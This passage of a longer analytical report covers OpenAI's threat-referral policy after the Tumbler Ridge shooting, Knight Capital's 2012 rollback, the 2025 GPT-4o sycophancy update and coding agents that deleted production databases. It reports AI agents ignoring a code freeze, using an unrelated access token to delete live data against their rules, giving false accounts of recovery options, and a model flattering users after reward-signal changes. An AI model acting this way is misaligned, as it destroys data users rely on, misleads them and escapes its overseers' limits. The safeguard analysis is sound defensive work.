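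Narrower triggers reduce the number of conversations that staff read. Suppose the software in the example flagged only users who repeatedly returned to the subject of an attack, and that it then caught 250 planners and wrongly flagged 1,000 other people. One flag in five would be right, and staff would read the conversations of 99,000 fewer innocent people. But the software would miss another 250 planners, who might include those who had learned to present their plans as fiction.

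A pattern of refused requests can be easier to detect than a plan. In the same court filing, OpenAI said in its defence that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and had recommended professional help more than 500 times. Software can count refusals and could send a case with a high count to a reviewer, whatever story the user tells. Bot Mutiny does not break the refusals down by account. If many of them occurred on the second account, that account's activity alone might have given OpenAI a reason to look at it.

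Published figures would let outsiders judge the system as a whole. The number of referrals is a start, but outsiders also need to know whether the company is reporting the right people. The police would have to tell the company how many referrals proved well founded, and the company would have to publish the result. Missed cases are harder to count, because most become known only if there is an attack.

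### The lawsuits

The victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in California. In September 2026, staff and students from the school filed 30 more (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, the province sued OpenAI over the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

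OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 7 December it asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It contrasted itself with a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI's policy now goes further than the psychotherapist's duty, since a referral no longer depends on the user naming a target. If the court accepts the argument, the policy will remain voluntary, at least under the law that the court applies.

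The public may soon be able to read more of the conversations. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them entirely sealed. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints and most of their supporting papers publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions for material such as guidance on making weapons. The complete logs stay under seal while the parties negotiate. They would show what the reviewers and leaders had in front of them in June 2025, and so whether it was reasonable to rule out "credible and imminent planning".

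### Canada's proposed law

When OpenAI banned the account, no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats. On 10 June 2026, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would cover chatbots as well as social media and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules (Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The bill is now before a House of Commons committee, where the responsible minister cited Tumbler Ridge in defending it. MediaPolicy.ca expects changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

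The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, contains no general duty for chatbot companies to call the police. Instead, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's was in 2025, because the danger need not be imminent. The requirement also avoids most of the privacy problem, since no employee has to read the conversation. But the user decides whether to contact the service, and somebody who presents a plan as fiction has not openly expressed an intention.

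The bill deals with police referrals mainly by requiring disclosure. Social media companies would have to report their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many notifications they made. Chatbot operators would likewise have to report their "criteria and processes, if any". A company with no criteria could apparently comply by reporting that it has none. According to the table of contents in Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), a separate section provides that companies need not proactively search for content.

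The government accepts that the bill affects privacy. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake. Under that protection, a law that authorises a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. The protection restrains the state, so it is less clear how far it would help a user whom a company reports voluntarily.

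The new commission could fill part of the gap. *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, from the advertising lawyers' network GALA, notes that the commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police. Reviewers who disagreed with their leaders could then appeal to a standard that the company had not written.

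## Two rollbacks: Knight Capital in 2012 and GPT-4o in 2025

In April 2025, two months before it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It restored the previous version within five days. The American broker Knight Capital had tried something similar on 1 August 2012, when its trading software was flooding the stock market with unwanted orders, and had made the problem worse. Knight's software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but it needed the same things for a rollback as a language model does:

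- a known good version, meaning an earlier one that worked and will still work with the data and programs now around it;
- a record of what has changed since then, and on which machines;
- a way back that staff have tested before they need it;
- a person entitled to order the rollback without first having to persuade anyone.

### An old program on one server in eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated the incident. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

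The fault was in SMARS, Knight's order router. SMARS took a customer's order, known as the parent, and sent it to the exchanges as one or more smaller child orders. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part.

The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped the child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS, which left nothing to stop the child orders, and did not retest Power Peg. The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A "yes" sent the order to the retail programme on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

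SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error in SMARS, described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm had an accurate warning 89 minutes before the first bad trade, but no one had a duty to respond to it.

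Once the market opened, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and SMARS sent out millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes these led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

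This is only an average, since the final loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it closed the positions, but it gives an idea of how much a quick halt would have saved.

### Why removing the new code made things worse

Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts as soon as the market opened. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

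The team suspected the new code because the system had failed on the morning of a change, so it removed that code from the seven servers that had it.

| Stage | Code on servers 1–7 | Code on server 8 | Orders carry the flag? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the installation | Old | Old | No | Power Peg is present but never starts |
| Market open, 1 August | New | Old | Yes | Server 8 sends orders without limit |
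| After the removal | Old | Old | Yes | All eight servers can do the same |

The seven servers had been handling the retail orders correctly. Removing the new code left them with the old Power Peg code, while orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes". Each flagged order now started Power Peg on whichever server received it. If Knight spread its orders evenly, the share that reached faulty code rose from one in eight to all. The SEC's order does not give the time of the removal, so nobody can work out from it how much of the loss the rollback caused.

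The old code had been harmless for years only because no order carried the flag. To roll back safely, Knight would also have had to stop the flagged orders. With a list of the code on each server, the team could have identified the eighth server and updated it or taken it offline.

Knight could have disconnected SMARS, its order router, from the market without first diagnosing the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight had no procedures for responding to serious incidents and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. Doing so would have interrupted about 1% of US share trading, which is a big decision for an engineer to make alone without written authority. But Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so it would have done better to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards.

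### What the market access rule requires

The SEC based its case against Knight on Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to control the risks of that access.

| The rule requires | Knight on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Controls that prevent orders above preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the whole firm | No firm-wide limit that could block orders automatically |
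| Controls that prevent erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders outside set price and size limits | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but no comparison of the orders leaving it with those entering |
| A written description of the controls | Incomplete and partly inaccurate |
| A review at least once a year, and a yearly certificate from the chief executive | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS, and a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

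The most expensive gap was probably that Knight had not connected its account limits to its orders. The account in which the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so a limit connected to SMARS would have blocked further orders after about one second.

Knight relied instead on a monitoring screen that showed positions after the trades were made. The screen sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to memorize them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Yet Knight was capable of building an automatic shutdown, since it already had one for certain strategies of a single trading group.

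Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a disaster drill to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too. The SEC criticised this habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so other brokers probably learned more from the loss. One lesson in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, was that brokers should have controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Fixed limits of this kind stopped most of a mistaken Citigroup order in 2022.

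### How an update taught GPT-4o to flatter

*Sycophancy* in a language model is a tendency to please the user rather than give honest or useful answers. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, became markedly more sycophantic with an update in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) noted widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

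OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it trains the model further on examples of ideal answers and then uses *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model's behaviour.

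The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A simplified, invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The developers are considering two changes that would each move 20% of the total weight from the main signal to user approval.

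| Changes made | Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one alone | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The training still favours the candid answer with either change alone, but it favours flattery when the two are combined. Developers who test the changes only one at a time will miss this. OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but it had no test that measured sycophancy.

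### What the tests measured

The update went through several checks, including an A/B test, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on prepared test questions | Generally good |
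| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's published principles for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the company had no check at launch for whether the model followed them on this point. It had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of its launch process.

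The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it largely measured users' approval, which the model had been trained to win. The test also captured immediate reactions, but a user may need weeks to discover that the chatbot's praise was worthless. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The update had good test results but "felt" wrong to some of the people who had tried it. OpenAI released it, citing positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

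The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, but OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days, with little disruption, while the testers worked out what was bothering them. This would have been more practical than cancelling an update whenever a tester felt uneasy, since a company that did that would rarely release one. The testers had no power to require a delay. OpenAI's reviewers were reportedly in a similar position two months later, when some of them wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge user to the police.

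### Five days in April

OpenAI's second account gives enough detail to reconstruct the sequence.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, it is clear to OpenAI that the behaviour falls short; late at night it changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
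| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the software adds before the user's first message. OpenAI could change it without retraining the model, and says the change quickly reduced much of the harm. The change did not remove the cause, because training had made the model itself sycophantic. The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new faults.

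OpenAI met the conditions that Knight had failed to meet. It still had the earlier model, which worked with users' current conversations, and it had people who could order its return. Because OpenAI could withdraw all the combined changes, it did not have to find out which was to blame, but users lost the useful parts of the update along with the harmful ones.

Detection took up most of the five days. The company spent the weekend studying early use and feedback. Nobody had tested the model for sycophancy before the launch, so users were in effect testing it afterwards. If the rollback had taken one hour instead of 24, the episode would have been only about a fifth shorter.

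Users had little chance of recognising the fault. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and it gave too little detail about the changes in its release notes. Users whose chatbot suddenly admired all their ideas might reasonably have believed the praise. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. The developer Simon Willison found its first account of the fault "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

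### Launch gates that only policy enforces

OpenAI also promised to change how it approves launches. It would treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an extra trial phase with volunteer users for some updates.

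These promises strengthen a *launch gate*, a pause point that a new version has to pass before release. OpenAI does not say in them who can block a release over the objections of the people who want to launch. It sets the standard and judges the evidence, and it can change the standard or its judgment. In September 2026 it introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting model behaviour that it considers unexpected or concerning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). Regular reports would help outsiders judge whether the gate is working, though mostly after a faulty model has been released.

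An earlier gate dates from 2021, when Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures of their joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's models in its own products, described the board in a 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. If a model crosses certain capability thresholds, the board reviews it before its first release or its use in a product. Staff document for the board how they have identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Microsoft then reviews the finished product separately.

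Several reports suggest that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the board had approved it. *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (Al-Sibai, 2023) describes evidence that Microsoft's Bing search chatbot was in use there, and behaving badly, by late November 2022. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) also reports that the chatbot, known as Sydney, had rattled users months before its public launch.

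Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the test in June 2024 in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished. He said that the company's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. Microsoft denied at the time that it had released the model without proper testing, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

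In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Windows Central, that Microsoft had run the Indian test without the joint board's approval, and that an independent member of OpenAI's own board had learned of it only from an employee. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Journal's reporter Keach Hagey, describes a second lapse. In the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one.

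The evidence for the Indian test is fairly good, because the 2023 reports drew on users' public complaints on Microsoft's support forum. The claim that the board had not approved the test comes from insiders, and the two accounts from 2025 probably share a source. Microsoft's 2023 paper lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the joint review. This does not contradict the reports, because the board could have reviewed the model after the Indian test and before the public launch. The policy's wording may also have left room for disagreement, because a product team could regard a trial in one country as testing before the "first release" rather than as the release itself.

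If the reports are right, the gate failed in two ways. Nothing prevented the test from starting without approval, and the directors who were supposed to supervise OpenAI did not learn of it through any official channel. Software could deal with the first failure, for example by keeping a new model encrypted until every director had approved its release. Automatically notifying the directors whenever a new model went into use would deal with the second.

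But a technical lock would not have stopped the sycophantic update, because the people entitled to approve it did approve it. Time pressure can also weaken an approval step, because a release can go ahead on schedule even if reviewers had too little time to find problems. The Sun Journal carried a report in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for the original GPT-4o into one week before its launch.

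Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for laws that require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Such a law would put part of the release decision outside the company, at least for models with new and dangerous abilities. The testing would be unlikely to catch an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025, which gave an existing model a worse personality.

### What a rollback leaves behind

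Neither company could undo what its software had already done. Knight had traded with other firms and investors, and its orders had distorted the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some participants got worse prices as a result, and others got better ones. Removing faulty code does not reverse such trades or restore data the code has deleted.

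In ChatGPT's case, the lasting effects were in users' lives and their saved conversations. Suppose the chatbot encouraged a user on Saturday to stop taking a medicine. Monday's rollback changed later answers, but the user would still have the old advice and no particular reason to doubt it. If they continued the same conversation, the restored model would receive the earlier answers in its input and might build on them.

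Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions any attempt to warn the people affected. A short notice above each conversation from those days, saying that the answers may have been too agreeable, would have reached most of them without employees having to read the conversations. Carmakers do something similar when they notify the owners of a recalled model.

Withdrawing a model is also difficult because some users want to keep it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model. Some had also become attached to GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models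 tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a complacent, people-pleasing style. That was the model after the rollback, so the "known good" version of April 2025 was good mainly in comparison with the update.

Protests like these are hard to interpret as evidence about safety. People who had built their work around GPT-4o had good reason to complain about losing it without notice. But a flattering chatbot may do the most harm to those who rely on it most, and they are likely to object the loudest when it disappears. A company that treats their objections as proof of the model's value repeats the mistake OpenAI made with the A/B test, which was to take users' preference for a model as evidence that it was good for them.

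The second time, OpenAI gave users notice and kept to its decision. It announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, but 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be half a million people. Two weeks' notice is reasonable for a planned retirement, but in an emergency it would mean two more weeks of harm. A company that may have to withdraw a model overnight could prepare its users in advance, for instance by letting them export their conversations and try the replacement while the old model is still running.

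The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that software developers could still reach GPT-4o through the company's programming interface. Shortly before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making their own substitutes. An incomplete retirement may not matter much when a company is only reducing the number of models it offers. But a company that withdrew a model because it was dangerous would have to close the programming interface too, and every product that other companies had built on the model would stop working at the same time.

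## Coding agents that deleted live databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

Knight Capital and OpenAI rolled back software, but two small companies had to recover data after AI coding agents deleted their live databases. One lost its data in July 2025 while building an app on the platform Replit, and the other, PocketOS, lost its data in April 2026. Both believed for a time that the data was gone, but they recovered it.

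### What a coding agent can reach

A *coding agent* is a language model inside a program that can run commands. The developer describes a task, and the model writes a command, such as one to read a file or run a test. The program runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next one. This continues until the model reports that it has finished, often without anyone reading the commands in between.

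Coding agents send some commands to other companies' computers through an API, an interface that lets one program send instructions to another. The service that receives a command checks its *access token*, a string of characters that gives whoever holds it certain permissions. This check usually doesn't distinguish between a developer, a script and an agent, so if a developer leaves a token in a file that the agent can read, the agent can use it.

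Developers normally keep the *production* system, which real customers use, separate from a development or *staging* copy, where they test changes. An agent can do little lasting harm in the copy as long as nothing there gives it access to production.

### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. A company can enforce a freeze by revoking permission to make changes, but Lemkin could only type the instruction into the chat. SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters and that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true freeze.

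The agent could still write to the database. After some queries returned no results, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had assumed that the development version had its own database, but it shared one with the live app.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he was able to recover the data manually, as Fortune reported. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Its article, which was sceptical of the affair, called "production" a grand term for what looked like a pet project and noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts. Outsiders therefore cannot check what led to the deletion, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had happened and called it "unacceptable".

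Masad announced separate development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risk to their code. The separation matters most, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, however it interprets its instructions. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

Replit has since added more recovery options. In October 2025, its head of developer relations announced that Replit would keep deleted databases for seven days (Palmer, 2025). Its agent also creates checkpoints that hold the project's files, the conversation with the agent and the contents of the database. Rolling back to a checkpoint now affects only the development database, and the live database has a separate restore procedure.

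### The agent's account is not a log

Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the rollback. A language model answers questions about its own actions as it answers any other, by producing text that fits its input. If the input does not show whether a backup exists, the answer can be wrong and still sound certain. SaaStr describes the false claim as an attempt at concealment, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollback, which would be enough to explain the error without deception.

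In May 2026, by contrast, a user of the cloud provider Railway reported a deletion that had not happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a post on Railway's support forum, danniel-porto wrote that the company's agent had erased the database's storage and suggested looking for a backup. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so the system had never applied them. The agent had only drafted the deletion, and the status labels were better evidence of that than the agent's message.

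PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published what he called his agent's confession, which listed the rules it had broken. Futurism cautioned that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The confession may be accurate, but the model wrote it after the event, in answer to a question that presumed a mistake. The request that deleted the data is firmer evidence, because Crane and Railway both published it. An auditor needs a log from the service that received the command, showing which token was used, when, and what changed. The agent should not be able to edit that log.

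### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it came across login details that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a disk-like unit of storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data.

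It needed a token to do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the production database along with its backups. This took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would have had almost no time to react.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that keeps earlier versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a volume at a cloud provider. The rule's purpose was clear enough, but the case shows how hard it is to list every dangerous action in advance. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advisory and that the services an agent calls have to enforce the limits.

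Reports disagree about when the deletion happened. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) implies that it happened on Saturday, but that was the day of Crane's post. The widely repeated figure of 30 hours is the time between the deletion and the post, when the data was still missing.

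| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the volume, and Crane contacts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes |
| Saturday 25 April | Renters arrive to collect cars that PocketOS's customers have no record of; PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup |
| Sunday 26 April | Railway recovers the missing data |
| Friday 1 May | Railway's list of product changes announces a 48-hour delay for deletions through the API |

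Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* shows Crane's post about the recovery, dated 27 April. A post made on Sunday evening in America would show that date in Europe, so the disruption probably lasted about two days.

Crane and Cooper both say that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway could restore the data, but the case took two days to reach somebody who would do it. A Railway spokeswoman told TechRepublic that much of the delay arose because a support engineer believed someone was already working on the ticket (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). This explanation doesn't fit well with Crane's first post, which quotes a reply from Cooper that such a deletion "shouldn't be possible". Evidently that reply did not lead anyone to start the recovery.

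### Which actions can be undone

Computer engineers sort an agent's actions by what it would take to correct them. A *compensating action* offsets an earlier action without erasing it, as a refund offsets a payment.

| Kind of action | Example | How to put it right | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing code under version control | Restore the saved version | A log, with no need to ask first |
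| Repairable by a compensating action | Charging a customer's card | Refund the money and explain the mistake | Limits on the amount and number, with later review |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a database, or sending private data to a stranger | Nothing restores the earlier state | A person's approval beforehand |

The same command can belong in different rows depending on how a service handles it. Before April 2026, a user who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Engineers therefore have to classify each way of performing an action separately. The agent is badly placed to do this itself: PocketOS's agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

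PocketOS also had to rely on compensating actions. While the recent data was missing, Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Restoring the old backup also created a new mismatch, because rolling back one system does not roll back the others connected to it. The payment company Stripe continued to bill customers who had signed up in the past three months, even though they no longer had accounts in the database.

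### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, the service marks data for removal but keeps it for a set time. Railway's version, which Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, described before the incident, works as follows:

1. The service checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the user has set one up.
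2. It records the time at which it will delete the volume.
3. It emails the administrators.
4. It waits 48 hours for someone to cancel.
5. If someone cancels, it restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data permanently.

The published code also shows how a deletion could skip all this. The program deleted a volume immediately unless the request asked for a delay and included both the user's identity and the number of a reviewed batch of changes. Delaying deletions by default, and requiring callers to ask explicitly for an immediate one, would protect callers who do not know about the option to delay.

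Railway closed the gap within days. Its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too. This would have helped PocketOS a great deal, but if an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the data is still gone for good at six on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Someone may notice in time if they read the email. Replit's seven days are safer in this respect.

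In the simplified code in Abdelwahab's post, a signal can also change the planned action from a delayed deletion to something else. If the new action is not a cancellation, the wait ends early and the deletion goes ahead. Developers may want this when they are sure they no longer need the data. But if an agent's token allowed it to send that signal, the agent could skip the waiting period and delete the data with two requests.

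### Restore points and separate backups

A backup restores data to its state at the time of the copy. *Point-in-time restore* can also recover states between copies. The database logs every change, and the service restores it by loading an older full copy and reapplying the logged changes up to the chosen second.

Suppose a rental company makes a full copy of its database at midnight, and an agent deletes the bookings at 15:12:09. The midnight copy lacks more than 15 hours of bookings. If the service also replays the log of changes up to 15:12:08, the company loses at most a second's worth. This works only if the copy and the log are both stored where the deletion cannot reach them.

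According to Replit's documentation, the feature is on by default for every new production database and covers the past seven days, so it cannot reverse a fault discovered after that. Customers on more expensive plans can extend this period to 28 days, and any customer can shorten it to six hours or switch the feature off. Users can preview the old data before restoring it, which is useful because they cannot return to the newer data afterwards. Restoring the data does not change the app's code, so a developer who wants both from the same moment has to restore them separately.

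Crane and Railway differ mainly on whether PocketOS's backups survived. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Railway's documentation page *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway keeps extra copies elsewhere in case a data centre fails. Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups as well.

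The two accounts are compatible. Railway restored the data, so a copy had survived, but PocketOS could not see that copy and depended on Railway to respond and restore it. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy with a second company, it could have started its recovery on Friday afternoon.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, drew this conclusion from a similar accident. Fortune (2026) reported that he was updating a website with Anthropic's agent Claude Code when a setup mistake on a new laptop led it to erase the live system, including years of course data. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after he paid for faster support. According to Chandler, none of Grigorev's preventive measures changed the agent. He made more backups in more places, began testing daily whether he could restore them, and switched on settings that block deletion. The daily test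 is easy to neglect, but with it a company could discover that its latest usable backup is three months old before having to rely on it.

Similar reports have continued. In September 2026, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Another agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a television series weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

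### Narrow tokens and approval outside the agent

Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, such as staging, but admitted that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Both are partly right. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But Crane needed a token for managing web domains, which usually belong to the production system, and a token covering everything in production could still delete its volumes. He needed a token limited by type of action, and neither he nor Abdelwahab mentions an ordinary Railway token of that kind.

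Railway now encourages agents to connect through a dedicated server, which issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the developer's machine and offers a fixed set of tools. The fixed set keeps agents away from old and forgotten parts of the API, where the PocketOS deletion happened. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

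For destructive actions, Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. Typing the name would slow a person down, but an agent can do it easily. A message to the owner's phone is better, provided that the agent cannot read it. The service should also hold the request until the owner answers, because a bug in the agent's own software could disable a check that runs there. Crane recalls that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in how its Plan Mode enforced limits, after an agent had deleted files despite explicit instructions to stop.

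Several of these mechanisms could each have interrupted the PocketOS incident.

| What happened | What would have interrupted it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
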